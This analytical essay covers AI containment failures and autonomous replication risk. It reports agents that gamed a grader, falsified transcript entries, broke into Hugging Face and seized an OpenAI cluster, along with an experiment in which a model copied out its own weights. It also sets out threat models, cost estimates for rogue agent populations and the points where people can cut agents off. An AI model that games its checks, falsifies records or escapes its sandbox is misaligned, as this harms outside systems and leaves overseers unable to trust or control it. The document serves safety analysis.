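### What a sandbox should guarantee

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy asked how to build a container for testing a very capable AI whose abilities and motives nobody knows yet. The container has to make the test safe, by keeping whatever the AI does inside, and reliable, by preventing the AI from tampering with the results. They warned that an AI might have reasons to interfere with the test, copy itself onto the internet or talk its developers into doing something dangerous.

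Testing an agent on a computer with no connections is nearly safe, but people learn little from it. If the programmer had first tested her transcription agent on a sealed machine, it could have typed up sample recordings, but she wouldn't have found out how it deals with angry customers or what it does with money. To learn that, she would have to give it real customers and a real wallet, or convincing imitations. Every real connection is a possible way out. Imitations are risky too, because an agent that assumes everything around it is fake may be careless with something real.

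Agents that write software need a connection because programs depend on packages, pieces of code that other people have written and put online. OpenAI blocked its test agents from the internet but let them install packages from Artifactory, a package store it ran on its own computers. Artifactory itself could go online to fetch packages. The sandbox was therefore only as secure as Artifactory, which many agents shared.

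### Four types of escape

In October 2026, Oliver Sourbut sorted incidents with AI agents into four types. An agent breaks in when it enters someone else's system without permission, and breaks out when it gets past the limits of its sandbox. In a full escape, it keeps running on computers that its developer doesn't control. An agent that infiltrates its developer stays on the company's machines but gains powers there that nobody gave it.

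These events don't have to happen in order. If someone has left the sandbox open by mistake, an agent can break in elsewhere without first breaking out. The developer can still end a break-in or a breakout by switching off its own machines. That no longer works after a full escape, and it might not work after a thorough infiltration.

### From a missing file to Hugging Face

The most serious case began two months before anyone outside OpenAI noticed it. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Other agents found it and left their own notes. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to make Artifactory send requests to the internet for them.

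On 27 June, a security alert led an OpenAI team to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked out Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, which unintentionally wiped the board, and restarted its tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage didn't yet know about the board or why it mattered.

The test that led to the break-in, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, each supposed to work alone, and left off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

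Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the new message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks asked for help by putting a message in the name of an Artifactory folder. The fullest account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who spent six days at OpenAI. They counted 53 agents posting within three hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000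 messages and files.

On 10 July, one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and shared them on the board. The next day, agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws to start running commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part, running code on 41 servers and copying four private code repositories and some internal data. They went from their first server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

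### Why they attacked

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not use this method because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had got the flag. Hundreds of them then worked on ways to fool the grader or tamper with it. They were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier test runs, which could show how the grader worked.

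Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in task solutions or other agents' records. Understanding or reaching the grader was the main motive for about 60%. OpenAI emphasizes the search for answers more, but the two accounts overlap because an agent could want the same records for both purposes.

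OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed on the first day by submitting what they had.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% joined in. That is alarming, but it doesn't show that 90% of all agents would attack a company if they could. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never found the board, and most of those that did were already looking for a way to cheat. Seeing others take part also seems to have influenced the agents. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

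A few agents refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). But the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

### How it ended, and what nobody could see

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted detection first revealed the attack.

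OpenAI still hadn't noticed. Its remaining agents went back to attacking OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July some of them gained full control of a research cluster, a large group of linked computers. An alert that day started the investigation that uncovered the agents' other activity. OpenAI stopped the tests, connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July and announced the connection publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face had ended the attack more than a week before the announcement.

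The outside investigators had unusually good access but a narrow remit. They looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the early message boards and the takeover of the cluster. They couldn't run the internal model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They estimate that their records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The agents had also faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so that the log showed one command while the computer ran another. Every example that Wijk and colleagues found was a small experiment that formed part of the plan to fool the grader, but more convincing fakes would have been harder to find.

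The investigators had some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. One of these agents described a change that another agent had made to Hugging Face's code, but didn't make clear that the change was deceptive. The totals of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they come largely from simple text searches, but the figures on motives are less so, since they depend on the AI's judgement.

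### Anthropic, Meta, Google and the British tests

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judges the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It finds no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents.

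This kind of recklessness differs from what happened at OpenAI, where agents often wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds and went ahead anyway. It may also be easier to correct, by training a model to stop when a simulation starts to look real. The finding about concealment is harder to compare, because Anthropic was judging its own models and the OpenAI agents had a particular reason to falsify records, since they thought a grader would read them.

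CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports a single break-in by a Meta model. Google's Gemini broke into three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

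The UK's AI Security Institute also had problems in its tests with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes attempts to trick real people into putting malware into an open-source project. An agent on OpenAI's message board had vetoed social engineering like this, so one agent's refusal is a poor guide to what another will do.

| Incident | Sourbut's type |
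|---|---|
| OpenAI agents get online through Artifactory, May and July | Breaking out |
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face, July | Breaking in |
| OpenAI agents take control of a research cluster, 19 July | Infiltration of the developer |
| Claude models enter outside systems, four incidents | Breaking in |
| Models from Meta and Google enter companies' systems | Breaking in |
| Models in the British tests try to plant malware | Breaking in (attempted) |

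None of these was a full escape.

### How far the agents were from living on their own

The Hugging Face agents ran programs on other people's machines, but the models directing those programs stayed on OpenAI's processors. The agents used a stranger's hijacked sandbox at Modal, a cloud computing firm, to relay requests and launch attacks. Nothing in either account suggests that they tried to run a model there, pay for a server or copy their own weights. This doesn't quite prove that no weights moved, because the outside investigators were not asked to establish how far the intrusion went. As far as is known, OpenAI paid for every token these agents produced, which puts the agents at Level 1 on Qu and colleagues' scale.

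They also had little reason to go further. An ExploitGym agent has one task, its goal is a passing grade, and its run ends when it submits an answer. Some agents volunteered for experiments likely to crash their own runs so that other agents could learn from the result. Others hesitated to give up their remaining budget but agreed after pressure from the board. An agent with the same skills but instructed to earn money for a year would have had much more use for a server of its own.

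The agents probably had the skill to install a model on Hugging Face's servers. Agents in Palisade Research's tests had already installed open-weight models on machines they broke into, and these agents had broken into Hugging Face, which was better defended than those test machines. But its data servers may have lacked the processors to run a large model, so the agents may not have been able to run on all 41 of the servers they accessed.

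No single agent had to keep running for the work to continue. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a bigger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Wiping the first board had given OpenAI only about two days before agents rebuilt it, partly because some of them ran a model trained while the first board existed. The habit of using the board was in that model's weights, so rebuilding Artifactory couldn't remove it.

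### Warning shot or lax sandbox

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, personally considers the incident a major warning shot. Six months earlier, the typical documented case of cheating was a single agent editing the tests it had to pass. In this incident, more than a thousand agents ran joint projects to defeat a grader, and some took steps to falsify the record. Cotra fears that future warnings may not be as clear, because agents that set out to fool people could hide much better. She thinks agents could be capable of running a hidden operation inside an AI company by early 2027. OpenAI also uses the words "warning shot". Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls the incident the clearest warning shot so far that AI is approaching dangerous levels of agency and intelligence.

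Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thinks lax sandboxes and trained behaviour explain what happened. OpenAI's findings support much of this. In one training run that fed into the internal model, agents sometimes earned rewards after probing parts of the system they weren't supposed to touch, and they did this more as training went on. Serious cases of unauthorised sharing between agents also rose, probably because OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in other settings. As for the sandbox, OpenAI's agents shared a login to Artifactory until July, and staff let the June test continue after tracing the alert to the test.

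Others are sceptical of the word "rogue". Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* stresses that nearly all the activity came from one internal model working on one set of hacking puzzles. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* points out that many powerful systems never do anything like this. No Tesla has decided to ignore traffic laws in pursuit of its own goals, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, doesn't switch to studying something else. Capability alone therefore can't explain the behaviour. But AlphaFold has no command line and isn't rewarded for finding ways round obstacles. The agents companies now sell have a command line and are rewarded in this way, so Newport's examples are weak evidence about them.

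Misra's explanation that the behaviour came from training is compatible with Cotra's alarm, because the agents still behaved that way and their training was fairly ordinary. Developers want agents that persist and work together. OpenAI had also tested the sandbox, and the agents got through by chaining together flaws that nobody knew about, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the escape. Similar break-ins at three other companies the same summer suggest that the causes weren't peculiar to OpenAI, although Anthropic's, at least, needed only a wrongly configured network.

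Cotra's forecast also requires agents to hide an operation by deceiving people for weeks or months. The agents in this incident disguised some malicious changes with bland labels and dodged automatic security checks, but they seldom reasoned about deceiving a human, and they posted their plans on a board that staff could read. The incident is strong evidence that containment can fail against present models, but much weaker evidence that those models have escape as a goal.

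### What the developers changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and removed Artifactory from the environment in which its agents ran. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the internal model, whose weights it locked in restricted storage. It also paused other work, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it delayed its Astra model, which has since come out. New sandboxes have two separate layers of network controls, so one failure shouldn't let an agent out.

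The company also changed its training so that graders give more credit to an agent that says a task is broken, asks for help or stops. This change addresses the cause most directly, because impossible tasks led to so much of the activity. It will be hard to get right, because an agent can also earn this credit by giving up on a task that is merely difficult.

OpenAI also now requires an AI monitor to check for signs of trouble in the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its present monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they should do well on it. They also depend on agents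 writing down what they are doing. The July agents did so very freely, and seem to have assumed that no grader would read their reasoning.

In June the alarm went off and the test continued, so better alarms wouldn't have helped. OpenAI is therefore also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it. The break-in at Hugging Face started on a Saturday, and the company cut the agents off on the Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

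Ordinary safeguards may help a lot even without these changes. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and scaffold its paying customers get, the tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100 in some comparisons. If the number of attackers had fallen in the same proportion, about seven of the 700 would have remained. The real number might have been even lower, because many of the 700 joined only after others had shown them how. But a single agent was enough to find the exposed credentials, and someone who runs an open-weight model can leave out all of these safeguards.

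## The argument that such agents could cause a catastrophe

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers and did little economic damage. A population of agents that bought or stole their own computing would be worse, because switching off one company's machines would not stop it. METR described this danger in "The Rogue Replication Threat Model" in November 2024. According to Palisade Research's summary, METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such a population as one that outlives the task it was deployed for and keeps running without authorisation.

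The argument that this could end in catastrophe has five premises:

1. An agent gets free with the means to run.
2. It gains money or computing at scale.
3. It withstands takedown.
4. The population becomes large enough, or capable enough, to matter.
5. The agents act harmfully.

If each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance of all five being true would be only about 17%. But one person can make several of them true at once. Someone who releases a swarm with a funded wallet and orders to commit fraud has given it freedom, starting money and a harmful goal, so only its survival and growth remain in doubt.

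### The evidence so far

An agent built on an open-weight model can get free easily, because its owner can release it. Escape is much harder for the strongest models, and none of the 2026 incidents was a full escape. Models also seldom seem to try to escape unprovoked. Palisade Research notes that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although the models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But experimenters can provoke attempts. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

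Agents have earned small sums, but Qu and colleagues find limited evidence that they can support themselves for long. One reason is that an agent builds on its own earlier output, so a small mistake can spoil days of later work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly reports that GPT-5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, while the estimated threshold for autonomous replication was tasks lasting weeks.

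That gap has probably narrowed a lot. Palisade Research cites METR's estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. Four doublings between August 2025 and December 2026 would bring GPT-5's figure to about 37 hours, nearly a working week. Two more would bring it to almost a month of working days. This is only an extrapolation, and the figures are for tasks an agent has an even chance of finishing, which isn't reliable enough for an agent that has to pay its rent every month.

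There is little evidence on whether agents can withstand takedown, because nobody was removing copies in most of the replication tests.

Agents will do harm if it serves their task, as the Hugging Face attack showed, or if somebody tells them to. Training prevents this only some of the time. In Palisade's first round of break-ins, the Qwen model with 122 billion parameters refused 77 of 124 times. Its refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could get round them by presenting the job as a hacking contest or a safety test. Anyone with an open-weight model can also remove its refusals by training it further. If nobody removes them, refusals would slow a spreading population, because each new copy might refuse to attack the next machine.

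Nobody has observed a population of agents large enough to matter, so that premise rests on estimates.

### How many copies the money would buy

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* gives figures that readers can compare with events. It branches off from the better-known forecast *AI 2027* in mid-2026, when somebody publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable model. Some people carelessly release agents built on it, and others give their agents cryptocurrency and a mission before releasing them. In the scenario, about 100,000 copies are running by November 2026 and about a million in early 2027.

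The cost of such a population depends mainly on the price of renting GPUs. Palisade Research reports that its small Qwen models ran on one A100, which rents for $1–2 an hour, and its larger one on two H100s, which together rent for $5–8 an hour. The table uses the middle of each range and assumes that every copy has its own hardware and runs all year.

| Copies | Yearly cost with the small model | Yearly cost with the larger model |
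|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13,140 | $56,940 |
| 10,000 | $131 million | $569 million |
| 100,000 | $1.3 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 1 million | $13 billion | $57 billion |

*AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024) cites estimates that North Korea stole between $600 million and $1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022. Agents that stole as much could run 46,000 to 76,000 copies of the small model, or 11,000 to 18,000 of the larger one. To run 100,000 copies on stolen money, agents would have to steal more than North Korea, one of the most successful thieves in the world, did that year.

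Rohlf also puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million. That looks high, but even a payment of $500,000 would keep 38 copies of the small model running for a year. Supporting 100,000 copies would take about 2,600 payments of that size a year. Honest work is also limited, by demand. If 100,000 transcription agents each sold five transcripts a day, they would need buyers for half a million transcripts daily.

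The most important assumption is that each GPU runs only one copy. A GPU can serve several agents at once, as in Guan and colleagues' worm. If ten agents shared each GPU, 100,000 agents would cost $131 million a year. They would also think more slowly, so the amount of computing they control is a better measure of their power than the number of copies. Using stolen computing would lower the cost further, while a sudden demand for a million GPUs would raise the price.

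A dollar buys much more AI capability now than when METR described the threat. In Palisade's tests, a small open-weight model on hardware that rents for $1–2 an hour did better than Claude Opus 4, one of the strongest models of a year earlier.

The timeline was therefore roughly right about capability, since open-weight models that could copy themselves under test conditions did appear in 2026. But the known incidents of that year involved nothing like 100,000 self-maintaining copies. Even if people had released 1,000 agents in mid-2026, the population would have had to double about every 23 days to reach 100,000 by November. Some agents might be hiding successfully, but a population that spends over a billion dollars a year would be hard to hide. More likely, few people have released such agents, and those agents have not earned enough to multiply.

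### Segerie's point of no return

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) in Paris, thought even before METR's post that the field was paying too little attention to this danger. In the question-and-answer post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), Segerie argues that if a GPU costs $1 an hour and an agent can continuously earn $1 an hour, it can pay for copies that do the same, and their number grows exponentially. Segerie expects the number to level off eventually, but thinks the agents could persist like an endemic virus.

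By that time, stopping them might be impossible. People would already be sharing the model's weights, so nobody could delete every copy. Shutting down the internet would cut off the logistics that feed cities. Even then, an agent could survive on a single home computer, or a person could download the model and start again.

Segerie distinguishes agents that can copy themselves from agents that can also adapt well enough to hide and resist shutdown. The early ones would probably be dumb, and society could stop them if they caused enough trouble. Agents with full adaptation would face selection for self-preservation, and Segerie gives a 60% chance that this would start a gradual, irreversible loss of control. Segerie thinks the first generation probably wouldn't kill anyone, but says the next one "seems terrifying". Segerie wanted a non-proliferation treaty before such models existed, and guessed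 that they might be six months to five years away.

Agents have since passed the $1 test for short periods. The blog-writing agent that Qu and colleagues cite earned about $1.19 an hour, and Earendel earned $5.24. Neither led to exponential growth. These figures are revenue, not profit, and each covers only a week. An agent that earns $1 an hour can pay for one more copy, but the copy has to find its own customers, and a second Earendel would have had to sell its prompts to the same few buyers.

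Segerie's point about eradication is stronger, because deleting every copy of a published model looks impossible. But a dormant copy on a home computer earns nothing and harms nobody, and once it runs again it faces the same prices, defences and competitors as any other agent. People already live with endemic viruses they can't eradicate. Segerie's 60% estimate therefore depends on selection making the surviving agents steadily more dangerous, and that argument is much weaker where people can detect misconduct.

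### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much shorter timetable. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6–12 months such a swarm might be able to take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His timetable is short because AI has begun to speed up its own development. He used the warning to argue that companies should slow the rate at which they make models more capable.

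The window runs from March to September 2027, so the claim hasn't been tested yet. Amodei was also describing what a swarm might be able to do, which is a weaker claim than predicting that it will do it.

His essay gives little detail on how the takeover would work. In Ortutay (2026), *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre describes some of the steps. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies. He says an agent trying to get around its restrictions could contact a cloud provider and start running on outside processors. It would either pay for them itself or run there without the knowledge of the people paying. Its developer could no longer unplug it, and it could spread by hacking more hardware or finding money such as Bitcoin.

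Security specialists quickly objected. In Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify says that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. She thinks it is more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel, another security firm, calls the idea far-fetched and complains that nobody has shown the steps that would make it real. Sabin adds that the Hugging Face agents lacked their usual safeguards.

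Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, makes a more specific objection. An ordinary botnet costs little to run because it uses hijacked devices, but an AI swarm also needs models and the computing power to run them. A company that sells access to a model can monitor the swarm and cut it off, and attackers who use open-weight models have to pay for processors. Lee calls this dependence a leash that defenders never had on a botnet. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay that today's smart models need massive data centres and that few places in the world could host them.

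Lee and Thickstun are right about the strongest models, but a botnet doesn't need to run a model on every machine. Guan and colleagues' worm ran the model on a few captured machines and used the others to carry out its actions. Captured GPUs also cost the attacker nothing, so the botnet is limited by the number of poorly secured GPU machines. Thickstun would worry more if there were evidence that models could replicate on other systems, and Palisade Research had published some in May, though with models much smaller than the ones he had in mind.

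Once it left its developer, a swarm as capable as the one Amodei fears would therefore have to keep using the developer's processors until somebody noticed, or switch to a smaller model and lose much of its skill. Of the claims in Amodei's warning, the claim that the swarm would be "persistent" has the least evidence. However, the July agents were active on OpenAI's computers for more than a week before the company connected them to the attack, and a more capable swarm could do enormous damage in a week.

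Agents could also do serious harm without taking over the entire internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to affect the whole world. The kind of harm agents would do determines how much of the five-part argument matters.

### Lasting crime and nuisance

Agents could add to fraud, theft, extortion and spam without forming a large population. A single agent that evaded takedown for a few months could defraud some people. This is the easiest harm to foresee, because agents are already good at much of the work involved and criminals already make money from these crimes.

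But an agent with a criminal owner can do all of this too. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that the realistic near-term worry is attackers using agents to speed up familiar methods, and that self-replication is less urgent than ransomware or stolen passwords. Criminals have begun using agents this way. Sabin reports that Anthropic saw malicious users move to open-source models after running into Claude's safeguards. An owner can also choose targets, supply money, launder the proceeds and repair the agent when it breaks. Since any agent that can cover its own costs can probably also make money for somebody, agents with owners should become common before ownerless ones.

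Even the *Rogue Replication Timeline* supports this objection. About 70% of its agents aim to earn money, and most of these send some of it to the people who launched them. Another 20% fight cyberwars with government resources. Only 3% have destructive goals. The scenario calls all of them rogue because nobody can control them any longer, but people launched most of them to do what they are now doing.

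Police would still be poorly equipped to deal with ownerless agents. Rohlf points out that fear of arrest does not deter an agent, and that there is "no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers". Arresting a criminal usually ends that person's frauds, but an agent the criminal released could continue them for years. Lasting crime by such agents is quite likely if people keep releasing them. It would harm society without being a catastrophe, and for some time it would probably be a small addition to the crime that people commit with the same tools.

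### Disruption of infrastructure

An attack on power grids, hospitals or banks could be catastrophic. Agents with enough skill and access could carry one out in a few days, without having to earn money or keep running for years. In 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. Ortutay cites the outage as a sign of how much depends on a few providers. The outage was an accident, and the update reached so many machines because their owners trusted the company that sent it. To cause a similar outage this way, agents would first have to break into such a company.

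Agents might change some of the conditions that, by Rohlf's account, made internet-wide worms rare. Early worms could reach a double-digit percentage of the internet's machines within hours. Later, software became harder to exploit, owners installed fixes sooner, and defenders learned to redirect and neutralise a worm's traffic while the worm was spreading. Machines also became more varied, so a single flaw exposed fewer of them. WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the worst recent worms, used the same flaw, which attackers could exploit reliably only on older versions of Windows. Attackers with a valuable flaw also came to prefer using it quietly.

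AI weakens some of these protections. A worm like Guan and colleagues' can try a different flaw on each machine, so variety is less of an obstacle. Owners who are slow to install fixes have less time if the worm learns about new flaws from security notices. In Palisade Research's test across three continents, an agent made three jumps in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Palisade Research compares such speeds with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion. At the test's pace, an agent that never failed could make nearly 270 jumps in ten days. But it would need that many suitable machines, and Palisade Research thinks that finding servers with GPUs and exploitable flaws is probably the main bottleneck.

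Defenders also have AI, and theirs is usually better. They can buy access to the strongest models, they have far more computing power than thieves, and they can study their own source code. Rohlf expects AI to help defenders significantly and attackers only marginally, since anyone who can use AI to find a flaw can also fix it. His 2024 view that models couldn't exploit software in real time is out of date, but this argument doesn't depend on it.

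The defenders' advantage depends on somebody installing the fix. Google can do so quickly, but schools, hospitals and water treatment systems may take years, as Ortutay reports. So the most capable defenders and the most vulnerable targets are often different organisations, and stronger models at Google don't protect a water company still running old software.

An agent also needs a reason to attack. Aguirre concedes that an AI system may have no clear motive for hacking a hospital, but thinks ransom money or a geopolitical conflict could easily provide one. An agent that runs on stolen computing would be better off if the power stayed on. Disruption is therefore most likely to come from people who use agents to make money or to fight a conflict, or from agents that damage a system by accident while pursuing something else. A severe regional disruption seems plausible with models like those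 of 2026, but there is much less evidence that a disruption could spread worldwide and persist.

### Permanent loss of human control

*The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that autonomous replication is an existential risk because it could make the loss of control permanent. Monitoring a company's service or shutting down servers would no longer work against a system that had spread across the world's infrastructure. It could hide, resist shutdown and keep improving.

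This argument depends on the agents improving. Agents that survive but never become more capable would be a chronic problem that people could gradually learn to manage. Rohlf thinks honest online work would pay for an agent's running costs but not for training new models, though crime on the scale of ransomware might. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, loose agents can only make small adjustments to their models and write better scaffolds, so they remain well behind the developers.

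However, the agents don't have to train a model to get a better one. Whenever a company publishes stronger weights, every agent with suitable hardware can download them. A loose population could keep up with the best open-weight models indefinitely at no cost. Its opponents would still have stronger models and much more computing power, which is a good reason to doubt that it could defeat them. That advantage would shrink if the leading companies slowed down, as Amodei proposes, while the makers of open-weight models did not. Slowing down would also give people time to build defences, so this isn't a decisive objection to his plan.

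Palisade Research traces how the largest AI companies have lowered the priority of replication in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, made it a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it from a tracked category to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. METR's work also covers much more than replication. Its *Progress Report* (2025) lists work on the overall risk of losing control of frontier AI, on capabilities that could lead to it, and on automated monitoring.

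By May 2026, METR was examining "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, in which agents run on a developer's machines without permission. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a model might start one because developers reward agents for solving a problem by any means they can find, or at least for convincing people that they have solved it. METR found that agents routinely cheated on its hardest tasks, and an agent that needed more computing power to finish such a task would find plenty on the developer's own machines. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) had already warned that agents could infiltrate a developer's infrastructure with malware, sabotage safety work and expand their presence on its servers. It added that a rogue employee could cause similar harm.

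A disaster of this kind is more likely on a developer's own systems, because an agent there can skip the hardest steps. It doesn't have to steal its weights, find customers or settle for a smaller model. The developer already pays for the agent's processors and may be using the agent to build its successor, so the agent could influence that successor's training. It would mainly have to avoid being noticed. An agent running on rented servers would have to survive for years to come close to the same position.

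The events of 2026 partly support this shift in attention. OpenAI's agents took control of a research cluster in July, whereas no agent is known to have set itself up with a frontier model outside a developer. But the two dangers overlap, because a hidden deployment could later become a full escape. Dropping replication as a threshold looks riskier now that a small open-weight model can break into weakly defended machines and copy itself onto them. A developer that finds a rogue deployment can at least stop it by switching off its own servers, as long as the agents haven't copied themselves elsewhere.

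## Stopping an agent that is already running on the internet

Once an agent runs on rented or stolen machines, other firms have to stop it. Most of them have never heard of it, and each controls only one of the things it needs.

### Where people can cut an agent off

Every copy of an agent runs on hardware that somebody owns, and the owner can cut the power. This takes seconds and works even on an agent sealed in a trusted execution environment (TEE). But the owner has to know which machine to unplug, and the agent survives if it has a copy on another machine.

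A hosting firm can stop an agent remotely by closing the customer's account. This takes minutes, but first somebody has to notice the agent, report it, and persuade the firm to act against a customer who pays on time. The agent will keep running if it also has servers at other firms, or if it runs on hijacked machines and has no account to close.

An agent that rents its model needs the provider for every step, so closing its account immediately stops it and every other copy that uses the account, wherever they run. The provider also handles the agent's prompts, which show far more about what the agent is doing than a hosting firm normally sees. Providers have no such control over agents that run open-weight models themselves. An agent that loses its account can also try a different provider, and Qu and colleagues point to services such as OpenRouter and AI/ML API that sell access to models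 for cryptocurrency.

Nobody can switch off a cryptocurrency wallet, but the company that issues a stablecoin can often freeze the tokens in a particular wallet. A stablecoin is a token that the company promises to exchange for a fixed sum, usually a dollar. Hu and Fangting expect control of ownerless agents to shift towards measures like freezing, which quarantine an agent without shutting it down. An agent can avoid a freeze by holding a coin that has no issuer, such as bitcoin.

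Freezing an agent's money cuts it off from its savings but doesn't stop it from earning more. Suppose an issuer froze the $27,000 that the transcription agent collected in the year after its programmer died. The agent could create a new wallet in seconds and have customers pay into that. If it had enough prepaid credit to finish a job or two, a single $20 sale would then cover most of the next day's $25 in costs. A living operator with the key can empty the wallet instead. If all of an agent's copies share one wallet, as in one of the designs Qu and colleagues describe, emptying it leaves every copy short of money at once.

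Cryptocurrency exchanges, which swap coins for ordinary money or other coins, can refuse transactions with an agent's wallet. This hinders an agent that earns in one currency and pays for hosting in another, but has little effect if the agent's hosting firm and model provider both accept the coins it earns.

Finally, domain name registries can cancel the name of an agent's website, and internet providers can disconnect a customer. The transcription agent has no website and gets its orders through the freelance site, whose staff can end its income by suspending the account. Internet providers also have trouble telling which customer to disconnect, because most traffic is encrypted. They can see that a server is exchanging data with a freelance site, but not that an AI is doing the work.

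The table compares four ways of running an agent. A decentralised network here means a marketplace where independent owners rent out their machines and software assigns the work.

| How the agent runs | Who can stop it alone | How fast | What may survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented model | The model provider | Almost at once, for every copy on the account | Scaffold, memory and money, which can restart with another provider |
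| Open weights on one cloud | The hosting firm | Minutes after the firm decides to act | Money, and any backup kept elsewhere |
| Open weights on many hosts | Nobody; each firm can remove only its own copies | Days to months, depending on how many firms cooperate | Any copy that a firm misses |
| TEE on a decentralised network | The machine's owner, unless the network can restart the agent elsewhere | Seconds for one machine; unknown for an agent that keeps restarting | Sealed memory and money, if another machine can recover the keys |

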